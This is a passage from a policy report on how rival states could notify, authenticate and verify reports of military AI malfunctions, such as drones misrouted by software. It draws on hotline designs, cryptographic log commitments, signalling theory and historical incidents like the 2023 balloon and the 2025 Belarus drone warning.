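| Time | Turned at 18:04 | Turned at 18:04; the last drone turned back at 18:11 |
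| Intended or not | Not intended; nobody ordered this course; cause unknown | Not intended; the software misidentified your ship |
| Action under way | We are recalling the drones; we do not yet know whether all will respond | We have switched off automatic route changes for these drones |
| Action requested | Please do not fire on them; please confirm receipt | Please tell us of any other unusual movements you saw |
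| Next update | 18:10 | 18:00 tomorrow |

The intention field needs a third permitted answer, "not yet known". Without it, an unsure officer must either guess or hold the message back. "Nobody ordered this course" is safer than "malfunction", because it is possible that nothing is broken. India's experience shows the risk of naming a cause too early. The air force did not need to know whether a connector or a crew was to blame in order to say that the launch was an accident.

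Stating when the next update will come gives the captain a reason to wait. The sender then has to send it on time, even when there is nothing new to report. If no message arrives by 18:10, the captain may reasonably wonder whether the first one was a trick. The request should also be modest, because it is easier for a captain to agree not to fire on eight particular aircraft than for a navy to agree to stand down.

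Some details are better left out of a notice. The first notice does not mention AI, because the captain does not need to know which kind of software chose the route. The follow-up admits that the software misidentified a ship but leaves out that it was looking for a cargo ship on an American watch list. The word "unarmed" matters most to the captain and is also the hardest for anyone on the destroyer to check.

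Existing formats contain parts of this template. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reproduce the message that the American NRRC sent to Moscow on 11 September 2001. It covered the action and the intention in two sentences and about 25 words, so a useful notice can be very short, but it included no request and no commitment to send an update. The centres' routine messages are more structured. Under the 1988 agreement on ballistic missile launches, for example, each side announces the planned date, the launch area and the impact area at least 24 hours ahead. Those fields suit planned events, so they don't cover an incident's cause or whether it is under control.

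The closest model for the two stages is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster. A state must report "forthwith" what kind of accident has happened, when and exactly where. It must then promptly supply any other information that could help others limit the consequences, including the assumed or established cause, and keep that information up to date. This separates the first alert from the explanation, as an AI channel would need to. Most of the other information the convention covers concerns the spread of radiation and helps neighbours protect themselves, whereas the captain of the destroyer mainly needs a reason not to shoot.

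Civilian AI rules allow much more time. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The EU's AI Act sets a general limit of 15 days for serious incidents with high-risk systems, and sensibly allows an incomplete first report. These reports help a regulator judge a company, but they do not have to include where the system is now, what it is doing or what the reader should do immediately.

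### Proving who sent it

If a notice can persuade a captain to hold fire, some people will have a reason to forge one. An attacker could send a false notice to cover a raid, and a third party could report an accidental missile launch that never happened to start a panic. Authentication helps guard against forgery by proving that a message comes from the stated sender and that nobody has altered it.

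After the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai, Sethi recounts, a hoaxer phoned Pakistan's prime minister posing as his Indian counterpart. Other accounts say the caller posed as India's foreign minister and spoke to Pakistan's president. In either version, the call reached the top of a nuclear-armed government during a crisis. Sethi links the danger to the lack of "predictable communication procedures". The hoaxer had to rely on an ordinary human voice, but software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording, so recognising the speaker is no longer good evidence of who is calling.

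Written messages are easier to protect. With a digital signature, the sender's device combines the text with a secret key to produce a code, and the recipient's device checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single digit of a position, the check fails. The signature should also cover a serial number and the time of sending. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine notice and resend it a month later. Signing and checking take a computer less than a second, but the two governments have to exchange public keys in advance and replace them regularly.

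A signature proves which key signed a message, but not who was using the device. An intruder who has taken over the sender's network may be able to sign any message, a particular worry when the incident is itself a compromised system. The signing device should therefore be separate from the command network. The recipient could also call back on a number agreed beforehand and ask for the code word of the day. The call might take a minute, and the drone scenario leaves only four minutes to spare, so the duty officer should forward the notice at once, marked "not yet confirmed", and call back while it is on its way to the ship.

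None of these checks can establish whether the content is true. A government can sign a lie as easily as a fact.

### A link that works when others fail

Signed messages are useful only if they can be delivered. In peacetime, an ordinary secure connection would probably be enough for the drone scenario. But an AI incident could also happen during a conflict, when one side is jamming the other's radio links, or after an intrusion has made a government's own networks unreliable.

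CATALINK is a proposed hotline meant to work without mobile networks, the internet or mains power. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute and two other research organisations, describes the design, which grew out of a suggestion by Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google. Each user would have a "Puck", a small, sturdy computer that only encrypts and sends short texts, and possibly images and voice. A network of relays would carry the messages by several routes so that some would get through. The design puts text first because a weak or partly jammed link may still carry a few hundred characters.

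The system would be open source, including the design of its chips, for political as much as technical reasons. Neither the United States nor China would trust a closed system built by the other, but each could inspect a public design and perhaps manufacture its own version. The system must also be able to confirm that the right person is "at the keyboard".

CATALINK's designers intended it for leaders and nuclear commanders, not duty officers, but parts of it would suit an AI channel well. The Nautilus Institute suggests that a similar device could help a company's incident-response team when an attacker has compromised its systems and passwords. A military headquarters that suspects tampering with its command software would be in the same position and would want to send its notice by other means.

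The project was still a long way from service at its last public update. In 2020 the next step was to build a prototype. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank that now leads the project, set up a working group of experts in October 2023. In June 2024 it described the group's work as promoting the idea and its implementation, which suggests that no pair of rivals was yet using it. Sethi, a member of the group, thinks technical and procedural resilience are easier to build than political resilience. The BrahMos case supports her view, since there is no sign that jamming or a broken line kept India from using the army hotline that evening.

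### Terms that mean the same in both languages

The drone scenario allows one minute for transmission and translation, which assumes that translators have almost nothing to do. The NRRCs' translators mostly handle treaty notices, whose terms the two sides negotiated long ago, but AI has fewer settled terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a notice about an "AI safety incident" could reach a Chinese commander as a report of a security breach. The US government's use of "super intelligence" for AI in general could also mislead, because a Chinese officer might picture something much more powerful than a route planner.

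Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. The project has published three reports on AI terminology. Xiao sees a growing danger that governments will be unable to tell a technical malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. Shared definitions can keep a badly translated notice from adding to that uncertainty, though they cannot remove it.

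The glossaries come from scholars, so they do not bind either military. They were also meant for policy discussions, where participants can ask what a word means, while a duty officer with six minutes has no time to ask. For the first notice, the two governments would need a much smaller set of perhaps thirty fixed phrases, such as "nobody ordered this movement" and "we are recalling the aircraft", agreed word for word in English and Chinese. The sender would choose phrases by number and add only positions and times, and a Chinese recipient's screen would show the phrases in Chinese. Translators could then work on the follow-up, where explaining what the software did will need their full attention.

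## How could the recipient check that a reported malfunction was real?

A correctly signed notice can still be a lie. In the drone scenario, the destroyer's captain has about four minutes after receiving the notice to decide whether to fire, and can check the notice only against what the ship's sensors show and what the drones do. Examining American logs or rerunning the software would take weeks, which is too late for the captain, but the results could affect whether Beijing believes the next notice.

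### What the captain can see

The best evidence is whether the drones turn back. The notice arrives at 18:10, when the drones are 20 kilometres away, and the last one turns at 18:11. The ship's crew can see this on their own radar, without relying on the Americans. Turning back is also hard to fake, because a drone flying away is no longer attacking. For other systems, the equivalent might be a targeting radar that stops emitting or a vehicle that shuts down.

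An attack would probably involve more than eight drones, so the theatre command could also look for fighters taking off or ships closing in, and tell the captain what it finds. But if many headquarters share the same faulty software, a real malfunction could move forces in several places at once and look very much like a coordinated attack.

An invented example shows how much the drones' behavior can change the captain's assessment. Suppose that after reading the notice, the captain puts the chance of an attack at 20%. The drones have an 80% chance of turning back in time if the fault is real, and a 5% chance of turning back as a feint if it is an attack. If they turn back, the chance of an attack falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.64), or about 1.5%, and if they keep coming, it rises to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.16), or about 54%.

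A failed recall can therefore make an honest sender look like a liar. The sender can reduce this risk by admitting in the first notice that some drones may not respond. If the captain then expects only a 50% chance that the recall will work, the captain should put the chance of an attack at 32% instead of 54% when the drones keep coming.

The captain also needs information that does not depend on the ship's own decision-support software. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a Cold War alarm in which someone mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a massive Soviet missile attack into a computer at the US command centre in Cheyenne Mountain. American missile crews prepared to launch. US leaders discovered the error when they looked at the raw data from their early-warning satellites, which showed no missiles.

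People can have good data and still ignore it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed 290 people. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. Aegis later identified it correctly, but the crew kept to the first identification. The commander of another American ship nearby had worked out that the aircraft was civilian, but said nothing because he trusted Aegis more than his own judgement. A notice could reduce this danger by making a specific prediction, such as "the drones will turn east by 18:12", so that the officers on the destroyer know what to look for.

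### The joint watch in Colorado

These checks are much weaker for a state with poor sensors. In the late 1990s Russia's early-warning system had gaps, and many people feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), experts worried that a failing satellite or radar might give a false warning of an attack, though they did not expect missiles to launch themselves. Leaders would then have only six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

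On 13 September 1999 the US and Russian defence ministers agreed to open a Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, as Kozaryn (1999) reported in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*. Talks on sharing warning data had broken down that spring over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the joint watch was running by 30 December. Each crew of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators sat side by side and watched data from NORAD, the US-Canadian command that detects missile launches. If Russia's system malfunctioned, officers in Russia could call their colleagues in Colorado on a secure line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*.

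The two governments had struggled to agree on what to reveal. They settled on seven facts about each launch: its time, starting point and direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. Russia provided no electronic data of its own, although it could pass on information by telephone. Some analysts suspected that Russia did not want Americans to learn how much its warning system had deteriorated.

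The crews detected three Scud missiles that Russian forces fired at Chechnya, although the missiles' range was well below the watch's 500-kilometre threshold. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* notes that the two militaries were cooperating while their governments quarrelled over the war in Chechnya. The date change caused no major problems, and the centre closed in mid-January. Before the date change, US deputy defence secretary John Hamre had said that the Pentagon was not really worried about false reports from Russian warning systems, according to The Washington Times (1999).

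Rivals can therefore set up a shared watch within months when both recognise that they face a specific, temporary danger. But the crews never had to resolve a false alarm. If Russian screens had shown incoming missiles, commanders in Moscow would have had to trust an American feed that showed none. Having their own officers in the room was better than getting a telephone call from an American, but those officers could see only the data the Americans chose to provide.

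### The centre in Moscow that never opened

Officials hoped that the Colorado centre would be a trial run for a permanent one. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in September 1998 to share information on missile launches, and Clinton and President Putin signed an agreement for a Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) describes a centre under two heads with equal rights, one from each country. Its staff would exchange data on launches that either side's warning system detected and resolve "possible ambiguous situations". They would start with long-range missiles and space rockets, then add shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) gives the planned staff as 16 Americans and 19 Russians working around the clock, with 62 more Russians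 in support.

Each side would send processed data, in near real time if possible, without naming the sensor it came from. In *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, Steinbruner doubted that this would be enough. The reports would give launch times only to the nearest minute and would distinguish only single launches from multiple ones, but commanders would most need to know an attack's size and targets. The reports would also omit margins of error, so Russia could not easily compare them with its own data. He expected the centre to be modestly useful in normal times but feared that filtered or delayed data might cause suspicion in a confrontation. He wanted the two sides to share raw sensor output and their methods of interpreting it, which would have required the United States to give up more secrecy.

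The plan first stalled over taxes and liability, which the agreement had left for later. Construction could not begin until the two governments had settled liability. Fox News reported a Pentagon official's complaint that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction. President George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, also cared more about missile defence than about the project. By June 2001 the building was abandoned, and Steinbruner cites a report that local teenagers drank there.

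In 2006 the two governments settled their tax and liability disputes over another project, which suggested a way forward. But in April 2007 Russian officials told Arms Control Today ("U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle") that Moscow would lose interest in the JDEC if the United States put missile interceptors in Poland. They did not want to reveal sensitive details of Russia's warning system to a country building defences nearby. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), the United States proposed other joint data centres in 2007 and 2011, and the Pentagon suspended military contacts in March 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Alberque and colleagues write that the two sides eventually abandoned the JDEC after Russia violated the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles.

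By contrast, the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches is still in force. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. This suggests using something much smaller than the JDEC for AI incidents. For example, the sender of a notice could share a live feed of the eight drones' positions until they landed. The Chinese side could compare the feed with its own radar, and would learn little beyond what it could already see. But the feed would not show why the drones had turned.

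### Fingerprinting the logs

The logs at the drones' headquarters are the best record of why the drones turned, but no military will give them to a rival during an incident. The sender can instead provide a hash commitment to the logs immediately and disclose parts of them later, and the recipient can use the commitment to check that those parts haven't been changed since.

A hash function is a public algorithm that turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives its two essential properties: only the original file produces that fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file. In the drone scenario, the procedure would be as follows:

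1. At 18:05 a computer at the American headquarters copies the logs, including the route commands and the operators' actions, and adds a long random number to each entry.
2. The computer calculates a fingerprint of the copy, which takes less than a second for a log of modest size.
3. The duty officer sends the fingerprint with the first notice at 18:06, and the Chinese side stores it.
4. Weeks later, the United States discloses some of the entries and their random numbers.
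5. Chinese specialists apply the same hash function to what they have received and compare the result with the stored fingerprint.

Log entries are short and predictable, so without the random numbers a Chinese analyst could guess likely entries, hash each one and look for a match.

A single fingerprint of the whole file would force the United States to disclose everything or nothing. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, allows partial disclosure. Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function. The computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one fingerprint, the root, is left:

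root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

The notice contains only the root. To disclose entry C without revealing A, B or D, the United States later sends C, the fingerprint H(D), and the combined fingerprint of A and B. The Chinese side hashes C, combines the result with H(D), combines that with the fingerprint of A and B, and checks that the final result matches the root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so proving one entry in a log of a million takes about 20 fingerprints. *Right to History* (2026), which applies this method to the actions of AI agents, cites earlier work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was only three kilobytes, which even a poor connection could carry.

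A match shows that nobody changed the disclosed entries after the United States sent the root, but the entries could have been false from the start. If American officers had planned an attack and wanted to disguise it as a malfunction, they could have written a false log the day before and sent its root at 18:06.

Sending fingerprints routinely, perhaps every hour, would make this harder, because the United States could not alter earlier days' records to fit its story. *Mandato* (2026) describes a suitable log for AI agents, in which each record includes the fingerprint of the one before and an independent service timestamps the log at intervals. It states that an auditor could confirm the log is complete without trusting the operator. "Complete" can only mean that nobody has removed a record, because the software's log would not show that an officer gave the order by telephone.

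The sender might also disclose only the entries that support its account. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a warhead-tracking scheme that addresses this by letting each side challenge the other's past commitments. The scheme calculates every fingerprint with both an American and a Russian hash function. It stays secure as long as either function does, so neither government has to rely on the other's standard. A US-Chinese version could use an American and a Chinese function in the same way. Researchers showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023, but that is still far from use between two rival states.

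Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that their scheme depends on accurate underlying data. They argue that both governments have good reason to keep their warhead databases accurate, since a misplaced warhead is dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose a false record. Their argument is weaker for command software, because faking one night's log is much easier than maintaining a false inventory of an arsenal for years.

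The recipient can test some log entries against its own recordings. If the American log shows that a drone received its new course at 18:04, the destroyer's radar should have recorded the turn moments later. The START I nuclear treaty of 1991 made such comparisons easier for missile tests until its provisions lapsed in December 2009. Each side gave the other access to the measurements its missiles transmitted in flight and, with a few exceptions, could not encrypt them. Drones could similarly broadcast a simple unencrypted signal confirming that they had received a recall order.

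But China cannot use this method to check the entries it doubts most. The log of a deliberate attack would show the same turn at the same time. Only people and records inside the American headquarters can reveal whether an officer ordered the turn.

### Replays, wreckage and neutral experts

Once the logs are available, engineers could try to replay the failure by loading the same version of the software, giving it the same data and seeing whether it again mistook the destroyer for a cargo ship. This can work well for conventional software with complete records. AI systems are harder to test because the same input may not produce the same output, as Jensen and colleagues found with their repeated crisis questions.

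If a real fault appears in only one run in a hundred, 50 replays would miss it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and it would take about 300 replays to reduce that to 5%. Failure to reproduce the fault is therefore weak evidence that the sender lied. Recording any random settings the software used would make the fault easier to reproduce, though small differences between computers can also change a model's output.

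The software may also have changed by the time anyone tests it. A responsible military would fix the fault quickly, and a system that learns from new data may change without a formal update. The sender could keep an exact copy of the model and its settings and include a fingerprint of them with the notice. The fingerprint would prove that the engineers were testing the version the sender had committed to. But the replay would also need the original inputs, which might include intelligence reports and the watch list that misled the software. A rival who saw those inputs could learn how to mislead the software again.

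Recent research on verifying claims about AI offers only partial help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts and describes six ways for states to check each other's AI projects. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. The researchers think states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but that states will probably be able to evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

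The paper concerns projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. A route planner may run on a few computers, and the recipient would need to know what it did in one minute, so measuring power use would reveal little. The recipient's own intelligence gathering seems more useful. If Chinese listeners had intercepted the American operators' urgent attempts to recall the drones, that would be persuasive evidence, provided the Americans did not know anyone was listening.

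Fujimoto and Benz explain why methods from nuclear arms control do not transfer easily to AI. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, a physical test whose result experts on both sides could accept. There is no comparable test for AI. Researchers are studying how neural networks reach their outputs, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

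Experts can physically examine wreckage, as they can a missile. If the destroyer had shot down a drone, Chinese engineers could confirm that it carried cameras and no explosives. They might also recover the last commands from its memory. But the fault in the scenario was in software ashore, so a drone that was working properly would have followed a bad order, and engineers could not tell from its wreckage where the order came from. Pakistan had the debris of India's missile in 2022 and still wanted a joint investigation.

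A neutral panel could examine evidence that neither government wants to show the other. Engineers from countries that both sides accept might run the replay in a secure room and report only one of three findings: consistent with a malfunction, inconsistent with one, or impossible to tell. Baker and colleagues suggest that states build small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure, and a panel could use one. It would be hard to find experts whom Washington and Beijing both trust, and to persuade a military to let foreigners examine software it still uses. If the fault is intermittent and the inputs are heavily censored, "impossible to tell" might be the most common finding.

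Even a successful replay would not show whether someone had triggered the malfunction on purpose. A person who knew that the software confused certain destroyers with cargo ships could add the right ship to the watch list and wait for the drones to turn. The logs and the malfunction would both be genuine, and the panel could reproduce the malfunction every time.

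## Why would a state report honestly, and why would its rival believe it?

Even genuine logs, radar tracks and replays may be consistent with either an accident or a deliberate deception. The recipient then has to judge the sender's credibility from what it would gain by lying and whether its earlier notices proved accurate.

### What the sender stands to gain and lose

In the drone scenario, an honest notice may save eight drones and prevent a fight at sea, but the United States has to admit that its software misidentified a warship. The PLA also learns that American drones can change course without an officer's approval and, if the software was secret, that it exists. Officials in Washington may also dread questions from Congress. After the BrahMos launch, India took two days to acknowledge a missile whose wreckage Pakistan already had, so embarrassment may be enough to delay a notice even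 when the other state already knows about the incident.

Candour probably harms the weaker side more. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo's argument that China finds it harder to be as open as the United States because, unlike the Soviet Union, it does not match its rival's military strength. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University adds that Beijing values secrecy and prioritises building its retaliatory forces over reassurance. If China reported faulty command software, a stronger rival would learn where to look for a weakness.

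A state could also benefit from sending a false notice. A navy that wants to know how fast a rival destroyer's crew reacts could send drones towards the ship, record which radars switch on, and then blame a software fault. A government could use a false notice to gain a few minutes at the start of an attack, but only once, because nobody would trust the channel afterwards. Probing seems the more likely abuse, because a navy could repeat it several times a year.

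AI makes it more plausible to excuse an attack as an accident. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by the US think tank CNAS, points out that a rival may be unable to tell whether an autonomous system did what its commanders wanted, even when the system works as designed. If such a system fired on another country's forces, that country would not know whether the shots were a message from political leaders or an accident. CNAS acknowledges that human crews create the same doubt. But investigators can at least question an officer who ignored orders.

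### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off, it commits the sender to nothing, and the recipient cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard theory in 1982. In their model, a sender knows a fact that the recipient does not, and the recipient chooses an action that affects them both. In the best-known version, the fact is a number between 0 and 1. The recipient wants the action to equal that number, while the sender wants the action to be higher by a fixed amount, b.

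If b, the gap between the two sides' interests, is zero, the sender can report the exact number. As b grows, the recipient can believe only rough statements such as "low" or "high", because the sender would exaggerate anything more precise. Once b reaches a quarter, the recipient does best to ignore the message. Cheap talk can therefore be useful between rivals whose interests overlap. Two navies that both want to avoid a collision, for example, have little reason to mislead each other about which way their ships are turning. But the recipient of an AI incident notice doesn't know whether the sender wants calm or is probing its response.

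A costly signal can help the recipient find out whether a report is honest. Such a signal is harder for a dishonest sender to give than for an honest one. Michael Spence explained the idea in 1973 with job applicants. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but a degree can reveal it, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. An offer of compensation is weak evidence of intent, since a government that staged an accident can pay as easily as one that had a real accident. Recalling the drones is stronger evidence, because it would ruin an attacker's plan but barely inconvenience an honest navy.

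In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between two ways for governments to make a signal costly. They can sink costs, which means giving something up now, or tie their hands, which means ensuring they will suffer if they later break their word. After an AI incident, a navy could sink costs by grounding for a week every drone that uses the same software, which would be a greater sacrifice if it had planned more probes. It could tie its hands by announcing that its drones will stay 30 kilometres away from the destroyer for a month, because any drone that came closer would discredit its explanation of the incident.

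### What a notice does to the recipient's estimate

In an invented example, the recipient initially puts the chance that an event is an accident at 70%, based on the political situation and its own sensors. Honest and deceptive senders both send a notice 90% of the time. A visible recall then follows 80% of the accidents but only 10% of the deliberate acts. The table shows the results for 1,000 such events.

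| What the recipient has seen | Accidents | Deliberate acts | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event alone | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| A notice | 630 | 270 | 70% |
| A notice, then a recall | 504 | 27 | 95% |
| A notice, but no recall | 126 | 243 | 34% |

The notice leaves the estimate at 70% because liars send it as often as honest governments do. The recall raises it to about 95% because it is eight times as common after an accident. In general, the recipient multiplies the odds of an accident by this ratio, known as the likelihood ratio:

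new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence after an accident ÷ chance of the evidence after a deliberate act)

The notice is still useful in this example because it tells the captain to wait and watch for the recall. But the 10% figure fits attacks much better than probes. A drone on a probe is meant to return, so its operators lose nothing by calling it back once the destroyer's radars have switched on. If 80% of deliberate acts also ended in a visible recall, the estimate would stay at 70%. A recall can therefore reassure the captain that the ship is safe without convincing Beijing that the approach was a mistake.

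A notice alone can change the rival's estimate if deceptive states are less willing than honest ones to send it. If deceptive states sent a notice only 30% of the time because they feared discovery, a notice without any recall would raise the estimated chance that the incident was an accident from 70% to 87.5%.

### What a record of accurate reports adds

A government that expects to keep using the channel has a reason to fear being caught in a lie. Suppose a successful lie is worth 50 to it, and having its notices believed is worth 10 a year. If it expects to need the channel for ten more years, it would lose 100 by being caught. With a 60% chance of being caught, its expected loss is 60, which is more than the lie is worth, so it does better to report honestly. If it expects a war within a year, it has at most 10 to lose and does better to lie. A record of honest notices therefore protects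 the recipient least when an attack is most likely.

A record of honest reporting also takes longer to build than to damage. Suppose the recipient thinks a sender is equally likely to be candid or opportunistic. Suppose also that a candid sender makes an honest mistake in one notice out of 100, while an opportunistic one sends a false notice one time in five. After ten accurate notices, the recipient's estimate of the chance that the sender is candid rises from 50% to 89%. One false notice then cuts it to 30%, and it takes about 14 more accurate notices to return to 89%.

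In practice, the damage from a false notice depends on whether it looks like a lie or a mistake. A sender that corrects its own error before the other side discovers it should lose much less credibility. The calculation also assumes that opportunists lie at random, but a clever one would report dozens of trivial faults accurately and save its lie for when it mattered. The recipient could then infer very little about the truth of a major report from a perfect record on minor ones.

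### The Chinese balloon of 2023

A Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023, crossed western Canada and re-entered the United States three days later. People in Montana photographed it, and on 2 February the Pentagon announced that it was tracking a surveillance balloon. The next day China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said that the object was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research. It said that westerly winds had blown the airship, which had limited ability to steer, far off its planned course.

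US officials noted the regret but did not accept the explanation. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, postponed a visit to Beijing the same day. On 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina, and the US Navy recovered wreckage from the sea. Within a week, the US government restricted exports to six Chinese organisations that it linked to military balloons and airships.

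After the shootdown, Lloyd Austin asked for a call on the DTL, but Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defence minister, refused. According to Freeman and McFarland, his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a dialogue. American officials had understood that the two countries set up the link for precisely this kind of event.

Part of China's explanation for the balloon may have been true. In September 2023 Mark Milley told CBS News that it was a spy balloon but had collected no intelligence, and suggested that the winds had been too strong for its motor. But China had also said that the balloon was for weather research. American officials were sure that this was a cover story, so they had little reason to believe the claim about the wind.

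The explanation also came six days after the balloon reached Alaska, when the Pentagon had already disclosed the flight. A government that had sent the balloon over Montana on purpose would probably have said much the same, so the statement was little evidence that the balloon had strayed by accident. Since the balloon could hardly turn back, China would have needed to support its claim another way, such as by giving the Americans the planned route or describing the equipment on board. If the balloon was there to spy, doing so would have revealed a secret programme.

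### The Belarusian warning of 2025

Poland had little reason to trust Belarus, an ally of Russia, when Minsk sent it a warning on the night of 9–10 September 2025. Russia was attacking Ukraine with more than 400 drones and 40 missiles, according to President Zelenskyy's figures in UN News (2025), and some of the drones were flying towards Poland.

Major General Pavel Muraveiko, chief of the Belarusian general staff, said his forces had tracked drones that lost their way because both Russia and Ukraine were jamming them (Beshenkovichi District Executive Committee, *Belarus notifies Poland, Lithuania about incoming drones this night*, 2025). Belarus said the exchange of information took place between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m. (Stezhensky, *Belarus says it ‘warned’ Poland of drone activity during Russian strike*, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus and Poland Share Military Information Despite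 Worsening Political Relations* reports that the exchange went through existing military channels. Minsk also said it had shot down some of the drones, but would not say which country they came from (Pozirk, *Belarus says it alerted Poland, shot down some of stray drones*).

General Wiesław Kukuła, chief of the Polish general staff, confirmed the warning that evening. He called it "useful to us" but said the cooperation surprised him because Belarus was escalating tensions on the land border (Petrenko and Pavliuk, *Belarus shared drone movement data with Poland overnight*, 2025). He also said that Poland "did not reject" the warning and sent back data on objects heading for Belarus (Polskie Radio, *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones during Russian airstrike*, 2025).

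Polish officials disputed the cause. Radosław Sikorski, the foreign minister, relayed the Polish and NATO air forces' assessment that the drones "did not veer off course, but were deliberately targeted" (Sikorski (2025), *Oświadczenie wicepremiera i ministra spraw zagranicznych RP Radosława Sikorskiego*). He counted 19 violations of Polish airspace. Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no targets in Poland and offered consultations, according to Michigan Public (2025).

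In November Lieutenant General Maciej Klisz, who had directed the Polish response, said that some of the drones, including decoys meant to overload air defences, had carried explosives. Krychkovska (2025) reports in *Threat from Russian drones in September was more serious than previously thought* that he now considered the threat graver than it had first seemed. The explosives made the drones more dangerous but do not show why they came, since a drone bound for a Ukrainian target could carry them too.

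The public evidence has not settled the question either. In March 2026 a Polish deputy defence minister told the speaker of parliament that military police had secured remains at 24 sites, but that the detailed analysis of the night was classified (Bejda 2026). The Polish broadcaster TVP Info reported a claim by InformNapalm, a Ukrainian website, that Russia had sent the drones deliberately to test a new tactic and that Belarus had helped. InformNapalm has a side in the war, so its claim needs independent confirmation. If the claim is right, Belarus sent a useful warning about an operation it was assisting. It would have given away little, because Polish and allied forces might have found many of the drones anyway, and it would have gained some credit for helping.

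The warning worked because Poland could use the information about the drones' movements without accepting the story about jamming. It could compare the reported movements with its own radar within minutes. It also took no risk by listening. Kukuła said pilots already had permission to destroy anything that threatened Poland, so the warning only helped them find the drones. Following the notice in the drone scenario would require much more, because a captain would have to hold fire.

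One useful warning did not change Minsk's reputation. The head of the Belarusian KGB had earlier claimed to have stopped drone attacks from Lithuania, which Lithuania strongly denied, according to ABC News' *Belarus claims it prevented drone attacks from Lithuania*. A week after the incursion, Belarus Files' *There was no drone at all* (2025) rebutted Belarusian media figures who blamed Ukrainians for the drones or denied that there had been any. In January 2026, the Polish operational command still described drone activity along the border as part of Belarusian "hybrid actions" to test Poland's air defences (ThePrint, 2026).

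### How people react when no crew is involved

People may forgive an accident more easily when it involves a machine. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides the best evidence on uncrewed aircraft, though it concerns a deliberate attack rather than an accident. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis, in which a fictional country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in an ally's airspace. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a remotely piloted Predator drone, and three that it was a plane whose crew of four had died.

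None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35. The discussions also differed in tone. Players who lost the drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". They still wanted to deter further attacks through diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force.

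Lin-Greenberg then put a similar case to 158 US military officers in a survey experiment. The officers could choose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Russia's actions in 2015 fit this pattern. It publicly ignored Turkey's downing of one of its drones in October, but a month later it responded to the loss of a crewed jet with airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels.

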